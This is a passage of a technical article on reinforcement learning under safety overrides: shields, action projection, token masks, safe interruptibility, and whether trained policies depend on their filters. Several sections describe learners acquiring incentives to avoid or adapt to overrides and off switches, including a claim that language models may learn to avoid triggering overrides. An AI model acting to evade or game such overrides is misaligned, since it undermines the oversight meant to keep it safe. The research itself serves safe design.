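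Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place. They compared recording the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and both the executed action and the penalized proposed action. Averaged over five learning algorithms, the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat training without any override. The results may differ because a quadrotor near its hovering point has little to gain from commands at the edge of the safe set, while the best route through a grid may run beside an obstacle.

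In the same experiments, recording the executed action helped under action projection but did harm when the override replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The harm was greatest for PPO, a policy-gradient method whose updates assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. A projected action is close to what the policy proposed, but a random replacement may be one the policy would rarely choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

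Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment together as one new environment, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges under the shield. This holds only if the rule for replacing unsafe actions stays fixed during training, because changing the rule changes the environment the learner is adapting to.

### Overrides that never let an action through

Q-learning is proven to converge to the values of the unmodified task only if training executes every action in every state infinitely often. A shield is designed to prevent some actions from ever being executed, so, as Langlois and Everitt note, the usual remedy of occasionally picking a random action does not guarantee enough exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the theory to several learners, likewise calls Q-learning safely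 interruptible only under conditions on exploration.

When the condition fails, the estimate for a blocked action stays at the initial value the programmer set, regardless of the action's true value. In the cart example, the ramp's true value is −10, but the learner never discovers this if the record contains executed actions. With an initial value of 0, it chooses the lift, as if it had learned that the ramp is dangerous. With an initial value of 5, it proposes the ramp forever, and the override corrects it every time.

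The error can also spread to other states through the maximum in Q-learning's target. Suppose a corridor leads to the ramp and the lift, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With an initial value of 5 for the ramp, Q-learning values the corridor at 4.5, although the most the cart can earn there is worth 1.8. The cart would then pass up another corridor that leads to a guaranteed reward of 4, which is worth 3.6. An initial value of zero can also be too high. If every step gives a negative reward, zero is higher than any true value, so blocked actions look like the best ones available.

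Simulation-Oversight met the condition because its supervisor was imperfect. During training, the learner picked a random action a tenth of the time, and the supervisor sampled a single action from the same policy. About one time in 15, the sampled action was not the exploit, so the supervisor let the learner's real action go ahead.

Orseau and Armstrong deliberately let some interruptions fail in their theory. In one schedule, an interruption fails at step $t$ with probability $c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c=1$, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps, and about 5% after a billion. A smaller constant reduces the failures but also slows the exploration that the proof relies on. Another schedule counts visits to each state, and after a million visits one in a thousand interruptions there fails. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the failure rate could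 fall faster. Some failures during training might be acceptable for a warehouse robot's stop button, but not for a shield that keeps an agent from going over a cliff.

One solution, which Krasowski and colleagues describe for masked actions, is to take the maximum in Q-learning's target only over the actions that the override permits. This keeps the arbitrary initial values out of the calculation. But the learner no longer converges to the values of the task without an override, and it again has an incentive to avoid the override. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, if the override always forces the worthless action in the second state, the restricted maximum lowers that state's value, so the learner stays in the first.

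Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to keep both properties by continuing an interrupted episode in a simulator, where a blocked action does no damage. The accuracy of the estimates then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate table entry for each action in each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state also changes the estimates and probabilities in others. If an override always blocks an action, that action's estimate or probability may therefore drift from where it started, even though the learner has no data from taking the action.

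Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out what this does to actions that are useless in most states. In their example, a learner walks down a corridor towards a staircase, and the command to descend works only at the stairs. Every attempt to descend in the corridor lowers that command's probability, and because the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, the probability at the staircase falls too. They prove that, under certain conditions and without a bonus for randomness, the probability at the staircase before the learner first gets there is at most

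$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ adds up the downward pressure from all the updates so far. With 10 actions and $K=5$, the bound is below 0.1%. Penalties for blocked proposals could have the same cost, by teaching a network to avoid an action in the states where the override would have allowed it. Masking the useless actions during training prevents this suppression, because the masked actions then receive no direct updates.

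Large language models usually learn from rewards through policy-gradient methods, which have no table and no maximum. These methods raise the probability of actions that high returns followed:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Bigr]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Again the result depends on which action is used in the formula. If it is the proposed action, and the override depends only on the state and that proposal, then the override acts as part of the environment. The gradient then points towards higher reward under the override, so the method counts as reward maximisation.

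With a mask, the update also follows the correct gradient for the masked policy, provided that the formula uses the masked probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved this. The paper also tested a mismatched version in a simple strategy game, drawing actions with the mask but computing updates without it. The mismatched version's policy changed far more between updates. On the largest map, it took 49% of its training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for the consistent version. On the smallest map, however, it scored higher, with about 60 points to the consistent version's 40.

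Theory gives less guidance if the formula uses executed actions that the policy did not choose. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured actions the policy gave low probability. The evolution strategy adapted to the override by putting most of its probability on the worst action, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54, which matches neither pattern. Langlois and Everitt did not explain this result.

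The guarantee that Q-learning ignores an override is therefore of little use for a large language model, which learns by a different method and almost never sees the same long text twice, so it cannot try every token in every state even once. Reward maximisation is a closer guide to how such a model will behave, and A2C's behaviour with the off switch fits it. A model trained with a token mask and consistent records should come to favour texts that score well under the mask, including any that score well because they avoid triggering an override. How far training will take this is harder to predict, because gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and may never reach a strategy as elaborate as the one found by the evolution strategy. The tests by Leike and colleagues and by Langlois and Everitt used grids and toy problems small enough for a learner to try nearly everything.

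## Why overridden actions give a weak training signal

A learner improves by comparing the returns of different actions. Action aliasing removes some of these comparisons. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analyze the effect on training in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Token masks have a related effect, because a model trained under a mask never samples the forbidden tokens.

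### How projection merges different proposals

Suppose the safe commands are all numbers up to 1. Projection turns a proposal of either 2 or 20 into 1. The environment behaves identically in both cases, so the rewards contain no evidence that 20 was further from the safe range than 2.

With several command components, the merged proposals lie along lines that leave the safe set at a right angle. Take a convex safe set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and let $b$ be a point on its boundary. A direction $n$ points straight outwards at $b$ if $n^{\top}(v-b)\le 0$ for every safe command $v$. The squared distance from the proposal $b+\zeta n$, with $\zeta>0$, to any safe $v$ is

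$$\|b+\zeta n-v\|^2=\zeta^2\|n\|^2+2\zeta\,n^{\top}(b-v)+\|b-v\|^2$$

The middle term is never negative, and the last term is zero only at $v=b$. The nearest safe command is therefore $b$, however large $\zeta$ is.

For the drone whose two speeds could add up to at most 2, the proposals $(3,1)$, $(4,2)$ and $(12,10)$ all become $(2,0)$. Even more proposals become the same action at a corner of the set of allowed actions. If each speed instead has its own limit of 1, every proposal with both speeds above 1 becomes $(1,1)$.

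### Where the gradient disappears

In the earlier example of a single command with a limit of 1, if executing $u$ gives a reward of $-u^2$, the best command is 0, which is safe, but the policy currently proposes 2. Engineers can set up the training in two ways, and both leave the policy at 2.

They can treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner then estimates the return of each *proposal*:

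$$Q(u)=\begin{cases}-u^2 & \text{if } u\le 1\\ -1 & \text{if } u>1\end{cases}$$

This function is flat above 1, so its slope is zero at both 2 and 20. A method that follows the slope therefore makes no update at either point.

Alternatively, they can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and estimate the return of the *executed* command. The slope of that estimate at 1 is $-2$. But to find out how the proposal should change, the learner must multiply this slope by the rate at which the executed command changes with the proposal. That rate is zero above the limit, so the product is zero too.

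With several components, the rate becomes a matrix of partial derivatives, the *Jacobian*. For the drone's limit on the sum of its speeds, it is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix leaves the direction $(1,-1)$, along the boundary, unchanged and sends the direction $(1,1)$, perpendicular to it, to zero, so it has rank one. The learner can move its proposal along the boundary but gets no signal to move it towards the boundary. At the corner $(1,1)$ the matrix is zero.

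In theory, the two set-ups lose the same information. In practice, the learned value function, or *critic*, is a neural network that only approximates the flat region, and its errors leave some slope there. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic may therefore lessen the problem. Critic errors cannot help when the filter is a layer of the policy, because the projection itself produces the zero gradient.

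Randomness in the proposals also helps the policy learn. If it draws them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centred on 2, about 16% fall below the limit of 1. Nearly all of those get more reward than the rest, so training moves the centre down. If the curve is centred on 20, practically none fall below the limit, and the policy stays where it is.

### When the two set-ups agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. The two set-ups are otherwise the same. In each, a proposed action goes through the projection and then produces a reward and a new state.

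With A2C and similar methods, even two training runs that start with the same parameters make the same updates at every step. These methods use a randomised policy and a critic that estimates the value of states, not of actions, so the critic never has to evaluate an unsafe proposal. The update uses the probability of the proposed action either way.

The set-ups behave differently with algorithms such as TD3, which train a deterministic policy by following the gradient of a critic that evaluates actions. For these algorithms, the choice of set-up can determine the final policy.

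This is consistent with the theorem by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter need not reduce long-run reward. Their theorem concerns the best policy under the filter, while aliasing affects how easily a learner finds that policy. They leave the rate of convergence to future work, but in their experiments SAC, another algorithm with a randomised policy, converged well under two kinds of filter.

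### Three remedies and four tasks

The usual remedy charges the learner for each correction. If $\Phi(u)$ is the executed command, the reward becomes

$$r-w\,\|u-\Phi(u)\|^2$$

where $w$ is a weight that the engineer picks. In the one-dimensional example, a proposal of 2 now costs $w$ and a proposal of 20 costs $361w$. The slopes are $-2w$ and $-38w$, so the pull back towards the safe set gets stronger with distance.

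When the filter is a layer of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the Jacobian, so engineers add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This extra loss covers only the current step, and its slope shrinks to zero at the boundary. In the example, it would move the proposal from 2 towards 1 but not on to 0.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a third option, a *penalty critic*, which is a second value function that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties from the proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the projection. Because it includes later corrections, it can also favour commands well inside the safe set when commands at the edge would lead to more corrections.

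They compared these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows TD3's average return over seven training runs, using the best of four weights for each remedy. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | … with reward penalty | Filter in policy | … with extra loss | … with penalty critic |
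|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. This fits the theory, since the Jacobian always loses rank and a learned critic is never perfectly flat. Both policy-side remedies closed the gap. On every task, at least one of them did as well as or better than the reward penalty in statistical tests. The remedies took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as training with the filter in the environment.

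The penalty critic did better than the extra loss on every task except navigation. In navigation, the commands that would be best without a filter are usually unsafe, so the best safe commands lie on the safety boundary. The extra loss can push commands only as far as that boundary.

A2C depended on a remedy even more. On the pendulum, its average return was −177.1 without one, −24.6 with the best reward penalty and −7.1 with the best extra loss. Randomised proposals were evidently not enough to overcome aliasing on this task. On navigation, however, A2C's average return was −19.5 without a remedy, and every remedy lowered it.

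The penalty's weight strongly affects performance. With TD3 on the pendulum, raising it from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. With A2C on navigation, a weight of 2 lowered the return to −56.1 and raised the number of interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. The penalty depends on the size of corrections, not their number, so a policy can need many small ones and incur little penalty, but that alone would not explain such a low return. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble on this task to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety.

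### What a penalty does to the objective

In principle, a penalty on corrections should be harmless. Replacing each unsafe proposal of the best policy under the filter with the command the filter would have executed gives a policy that earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. This policy is therefore still the best when the penalty is included.

This argument fails for a policy that must act somewhat randomly while it explores. Suppose a robot's reward is its speed, the limit is 1, and the policy's proposals vary around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a penalty, the policy gains by aiming far above 1, because the filter trims every proposal to 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the best target is about 1.09, and the average executed speed is 0.99. With a weight of 100, the best target and the average speed both fall to about 0.87. A heavy penalty keeps the policy away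 from the boundary, which lowers its reward in tasks where the best commands are on the boundary.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this trade-off on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure-eight path slightly larger than its constraints allowed. They trained policies with PPO and made three changes: a predictive safety filter corrected the proposals during training, a penalty applied to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state the filter could certify as safe. For comparison, they trained policies without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint and some without. The filter was on in all the tests reported here.

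| Training | Return (maximum 250) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

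A larger weight always made the commands smoother, but the return peaked at a weight of 1 and then fell. The differences in return were modest compared with the standard deviations of about 14. Learning speed and safety during training improved more clearly. Policies trained with the filter and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps standard training needed, although each step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes.

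On a real drone, the return was 263.5 out of 375 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty, 311.7 with a violation penalty, and 316.1 with the filter and a correction weight of 1. The last policy's commands changed 39% faster than those of the policy trained with the violation penalty. The violation penalty therefore gave most of the improvement without a filter, but with more violations during training. CoFiT's penalty on correction size is the same remedy applied to a more complicated robot, and it helped two humanoid trackers.

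### Forbidden options get no direct update

A mask acts before the choice, so a learner under a mask never proposes a forbidden option and never gets corrected. The gap in its training signal shows up in the formula for the update. Let $z_i$ be the model's score for option $i$, $A$ the set of allowed options, and $q$ the masked probabilities. If the model picks option $c$, then

$$\log q_c=z_c-\log\sum_{w\in A}e^{z_w}$$

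The scores of forbidden options do not appear on the right-hand side. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\log q_c}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}1-q_i & \text{if } i=c\\ -q_i & \text{if } i \text{ is another allowed option}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is forbidden}\end{cases}$$

Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four equally likely options, one of them forbidden, in which the gradient for the forbidden option's logit is zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same result and notes the odd consequence that training penalizes a permitted action that turns out badly more than a forbidden one.

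Suppose the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.5 and two allowed tokens 0.3 and 0.2, which the mask rescales to 0.6 and 0.4. If each token has its own adjustable score, masked training never changes the forbidden token's score. Its unmasked probability can still change, but only because the allowed tokens' scores change. Plain gradient steps keep the sum of the two allowed scores constant, so if training raises the better token's masked probability from 0.6 to 0.99, the forbidden token's unmasked probability falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

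Updates for other states or actions can also shift a neural network's scores for forbidden actions, but they do not teach the network which actions are forbidden in which states. Zabounidis and colleagues compared a masked network's internal features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. The correlation stayed near 0.8, but fell to about 0.4 when they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. This extra task supplies the training signal that the mask removes, which matters most if the mask is later removed.

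Penalties work poorly when most options are forbidden, because the learner is penalised only for options it tries. On the largest map of the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, usually only 2 of the 576 possible choices of unit were valid. On the three larger maps, learners without a mask averaged at most 1 point per game, whatever the penalty, while masked learners averaged 40.

### Sampling with a mask and updating without it

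Language-model training often reuses a batch of texts for several updates. Since the model changes after the first one, methods such as PPO and its relative GRPO weight each token by a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated token $y$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the one being updated. Before the first update they are the same model, so the ratio should be 1.

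If the mask is on during sampling but the update ignores it, the ratio is wrong before any learning has taken place. In the example above, the model sampled the better allowed token with probability 0.6, but the update computes its probability as 0.3, so the ratio starts at 0.5 instead of 1. In general, it starts at 1 minus the total probability of the tokens the mask removed.

The usual safeguard against large changes makes this worse. Let $\hat A$ be the *advantage*, which measures how much better a text scored than expected. PPO and GRPO maximise

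$$\min\bigl(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the stated range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$, a good text contributes $0.5\hat A$, so the model learns from it at half strength. For a bad text, $\hat A$ is negative and the smaller term is $0.8\hat A$, which doesn't depend on the new policy at all. Its gradient is zero. Wherever the mask discards more than a fifth of the probability, the model at first learns nothing from its failures.

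*Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls this mismatch "naive invalid action masking". It probably contributed to the large policy changes in Huang and Ontañón's mismatched version, since they used PPO.

The remedy is to save the mask and apply it again in the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes doing this with a different kind of mask. During training, the sampler excluded improbable tokens so that the model would not learn from low-quality text. One such method, *top-p* sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. DeepSeek's engineers stored the list of surviving tokens at each step and restricted the updated policy to the same list, because a mismatch would invalidate the ratios and destabilise training. They found that top-p sampling with stored masks helped the model keep its language consistent during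 training. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier method that also optimised the policy over a top-p vocabulary, taken from a periodically refreshed copy of the model.

The same arithmetic applies to grammar masks, but a grammar mask can discard nearly all of the probability at a single token. Top-p sampling at a level of 0.95 discards at most 5%, so the initial ratio is at least 0.95.

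### Training a language model under a grammar

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) deliberately sample with a grammar mask but update with unmasked probabilities. Their method avoids the factor-of-two error because it makes one update per batch and uses no ratio. They prefer unmasked probabilities because rescaling hides how unlikely a valid token was.

Unmasked updates also reach the forbidden tokens. If the model picks the token with probability 0.3 in the earlier example, the three scores change in these proportions:

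| Update | Forbidden token (0.5) | Chosen token (0.3) | Other allowed token (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, good text | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Unmasked, good text | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Unmasked, bad text | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

Training on a bad text therefore makes the forbidden token *more* likely. GrammarRL largely contains this effect by comparing each text with others written for the same input, so that the advantages in a group add up to zero. At the first token, where all the texts start from the same point, the updates to a forbidden token's probability cancel, apart from a small term that keeps the model close to its original state. Once the texts diverge, valid continuations gain probability after openings that led to good texts and lose it after openings that led to bad ones. Over time this should steer the model away from openings that the grammar lets it start but not finish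 naturally.

One test sentence shows such a trap. The task was to turn English into *glosses*, the capitalised word labels for signs in a sign language. The untrained model began with `THE`, to which it gave a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses that start with those letters, and the model had to write `THEREFORE-DESC` using tokens to which it gave almost no probability. This happened twice in that sentence. After training, the model avoided the trap.

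GrammarRL trains a model without correct answers. For each input, the model samples three texts at random and generates a fourth by *beam search*, which develops several candidates in parallel and keeps the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each text by how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Tuccio and colleagues tested the method on glosses, on classifying scientific abstracts and on extracting names from sentences. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the three Llama models, always with the grammar on.

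| Task | Model | Untrained | Untrained, beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over the untrained model was 9.8 points across all three models and tasks. On names, beam search without training did even better, but it takes about three times as much compute per answer.

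The mask guarantees that every training text is valid, so only the reward can distinguish good texts from empty ones. A blank field is always valid and usually probable. With only the first half of the reward, the 1B model left blank 23.7% of the name fields that should have had an entry, up from 8.6% before training. With only the second half, the 8B model's score on names fell from 75.2 to 59.7. Only the combined reward beat the untrained model in every setting.

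These results show that a model can learn to write well under a mask, but not that unmasked updates are the reason. Tuccio and colleagues varied the rewards and the number of candidates but didn't compare masked with unmasked probabilities, and they trained each configuration only once. The learned behavior is also specific to one grammar, so a new grammar requires another training run, which took roughly 5 to 18 hours on one high-end GPU.

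## Whether a policy trained with an override comes to depend on it

A policy trained under an override may work well only while the override is running. For instance, each of GrammarRL's models learned to write under one grammar. This dependence needn't worry engineers who plan to keep the override. A proof shows that they can build a filter first, train a standard learner inside it, and lose nothing in the long run. But the proof covers the policy and the filter together, so it doesn't guarantee how the policy would behave alone.

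### The case for building them separately

Oh and colleagues consider tasks with failure states that the system must never enter. They prove a theorem about a learner that trains with a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. If the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under the filter, then the return of the policy and filter together is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The filter also keeps the system out of failure states during and after training.

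The main step of the proof compares two equations for the value $V(s)$ of a state. One describes a learner that may propose anything but acts through the filter $\phi$. The other describes an ideal learner that picks only from the safe actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)] \bigr\}$$

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \bigr\}$$

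A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore over the same set, and the equations are the same. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has exactly one solution, so the best achievable values are equal. The result also holds for nearly optimal policies, because a policy running inside the filter visits the same states and earns the same rewards as a policy that chooses the executed actions directly, without the filter.

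The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The filter protects the largest possible safe set. A filter built on a smaller set still keeps the system safe, but the learner can then only find the best policy within that smaller set.
- The filter makes no mistakes and never changes, and neither do the environment's rules.
- Every training episode starts in the safe set. From anywhere else, no policy can avoid failure with certainty.
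- The learner converges under the filter. Oh and colleagues show that the filtered task is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so existing convergence proofs apply, but the learner must still explore enough.

For neural networks, convergence is the assumption most open to doubt, because action aliasing can leave a learner without a useful gradient.

Engineers can design the filter without knowing the task, and the learning algorithm doesn't need information about how the filter works, but the policy must still train with the filter on. Suppose a delivery robot trains without the filter and learns a short route over a bridge that the filter forbids. Once engineers add the filter, the robot may wait at the bridge forever. If it trains with the filter on, it can learn that it can't cross the bridge and take a longer route.

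Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. A small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive fast around a circle without crossing a surrounding wall. They trained each method five times on each task, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy before accepting a proposed action. With this filter, the car broke no rules in its ten training runs. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods trained without a filter.

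The final return with either filter matched or beat that of the unfiltered methods, and the simulating filter produced the highest return on the circle task. Both filters used learned approximations, so neither was known to be perfect, but the results suggest that a good approximation can be enough, at least on two fairly simple tasks. The step counts exclude the work of building the filters, including 2 million training steps for their fallback policy. Engineers can reuse this policy for other tasks with the same machine and the same failure states.

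### Why the best filtered policy may be fatal alone

Suppose a state has one safe action, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps the system where it is, and one fatal action, which ends the run and gives no reward. The filter replaces the fatal action with the safe one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, proposing either action then has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A policy that always proposes the fatal action is therefore optimal under the filter, and the theorem applies to it.

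If the policy proposes the fatal action with probability $p$, its return without the filter is

$$V = \frac{1-p}{1-0.9\,(1-p)}$$

This is 10 for $p=0$, about 4.7 for $p=0.1$, 0.9 for $p=0.5$ and 0 for $p=1$. Under the filter, all these policies earn 10.

With this tie, $p$ depends on the starting values, chance and whatever the network learns in other states. The tie itself doesn't push the learner towards the fatal action. Some algorithms, however, favour a particular value of $p$. SAC, which Oh and colleagues used, adds a bonus for randomness, which in a state with this tie favours proposing each action half the time.

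### What happens when the override goes away

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a policy comes to depend on an override. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, with and without a barrier-function filter, and with and without a safety reward that penalised proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or needed correction. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

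| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter failed in most layouts when it had to act without the filter. It did worse than a policy that had never had a filter, probably because the unfiltered robot crashed during training and received a penalty for each crash. The filter had kept the other robot from crashing, so it never received those penalties.

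Dependence on the mask was milder in a strategy game. Huang and Ontañón trained policies to harvest resources with a mask that let them select only valid units, then tested them without it. Removing the mask lowered the average return from 40 on every map to 33.5 on the smallest, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the policy picked an invalid unit in about 150 of up to 200 moves. It still chose a valid unit roughly a quarter of the time, compared with about once in 288 tries for random selection.

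The policy had therefore learned a good deal about which units to pick while training under a mask. The test was also easy, because an invalid choice in this game only wastes a move. If invalid choices were fatal, a policy that proposed 150 of them per episode would fail before it could propose anything useful.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a complete collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The best policy trained with a mask alone scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 when the exact mask was unavailable. A player who loses nine points of health and achieves nothing scores −0.9. This figure may exaggerate the effect of removing the mask, because the results table lists it under "predicted" masks and this policy had no trained predictor. A bad mask that blocked useful actions could explain some of the collapse, since even random play would probably achieve something.

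### Training a policy to act safely alone

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy filtered during training may rely on the filter. It describes an alternative, filter-aware learning, which adds corrections, safety margins or safety losses to training so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. In Yang and colleagues' test, training with the safety reward as well as the filter raised the policy's success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%.

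Most of that gain came from the reward. A policy trained with the reward but no filter did almost as well, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The gap widened to about four points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter more clearly reduced crashes during training and sped up learning. Even the policy trained with both failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts without its filter, compared with 10 with it.

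A stricter way to break the tie is to end the learner's episode whenever the override blocks an action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) let a backup policy bring the real system to safety, but end the learner's record at the blocked proposal with a reward of −1. In the two-action example, the fatal proposal is then worth −1 and the safe one 10. They prove that every optimal policy in this setup avoids triggering the override, provided that each state where the override blocks an action also has one it allows.

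They also bound the risk after the override is removed. In the simplest case, the policy's discounted chance of entering an unsafe state is at most the backup policy's chance plus $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy's return in training falls short of the best possible. This guarantee can be weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can reach 100, so a policy that falls short by a single point has $\varepsilon = 1$. The bound is then at least 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at all. A larger penalty tightens the safety bound, because $\varepsilon$ is divided by the penalty's size, but it loosens the companion bound on performance.

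That companion bound shows what the method can cost. Compared with any other policy, the learned one may lose up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the discounted chance that the other policy would trigger the override. If the best route often passes through states where a cautious override would intervene, the learner will avoid that route, even if most of those interventions were unnecessary. Wagener and colleagues nevertheless report that their method learned well-performing policies for simulated robots that ran safely without the override.

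Penalties based on the size of a correction can also misjudge how dangerous the original action was. A robot at a cliff edge may need only a tiny correction to avoid falling, while one in an empty yard may need a large correction to obey a speed limit. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) therefore constrains "imaginary" violations, which are those that would have happened without the filter. This comes closer to measuring how safely the policy would act once the filter is removed, but it requires a way to predict what the blocked action would have done.

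### Fading the shield out

Engineers can also let the policy meet some consequences by withdrawing the override gradually. In the earlier example of the delivery cart, taking the lift pays 2 and taking the ramp costs 10. If a shield replaces a ramp proposal with the lift with probability $p$, proposing the ramp is worth

$$2p - 10\,(1-p) = 12p - 10$$

This equals the lift's value of 2 at $p=1$, but falls to 1.88 at $p=0.99$ and −4 at $p=0.5$. So the learner has a reason to prefer the lift as soon as the shield starts to miss, while accidents are still rare.

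Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this on six small grid tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. After the first 1,000, they either switched the shield off at once or lowered $p$ gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks. A learner can commit at most one per episode.

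| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Fading the shield nearly eliminated violations, and the learner's reward stayed close to that of a learner with a permanent shield. The shield still acted much of the time during training, which must explain part of the low violation count in that period. The count of only five violations after training is better evidence that the policy had learned to avoid danger.

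Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, Carr and colleagues' learners committed about half as many violations as learners that had never had one, whereas Yang and colleagues' filtered robot ended up worse than the unfiltered one. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' learners kept training after the shield was removed and could correct their habits. The shield had also helped them find rewards that unshielded learners rarely reached.

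Fading out the override requires at least a few real violations. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. Fading also suits training in a simulator.

### Changing the override instead of removing it

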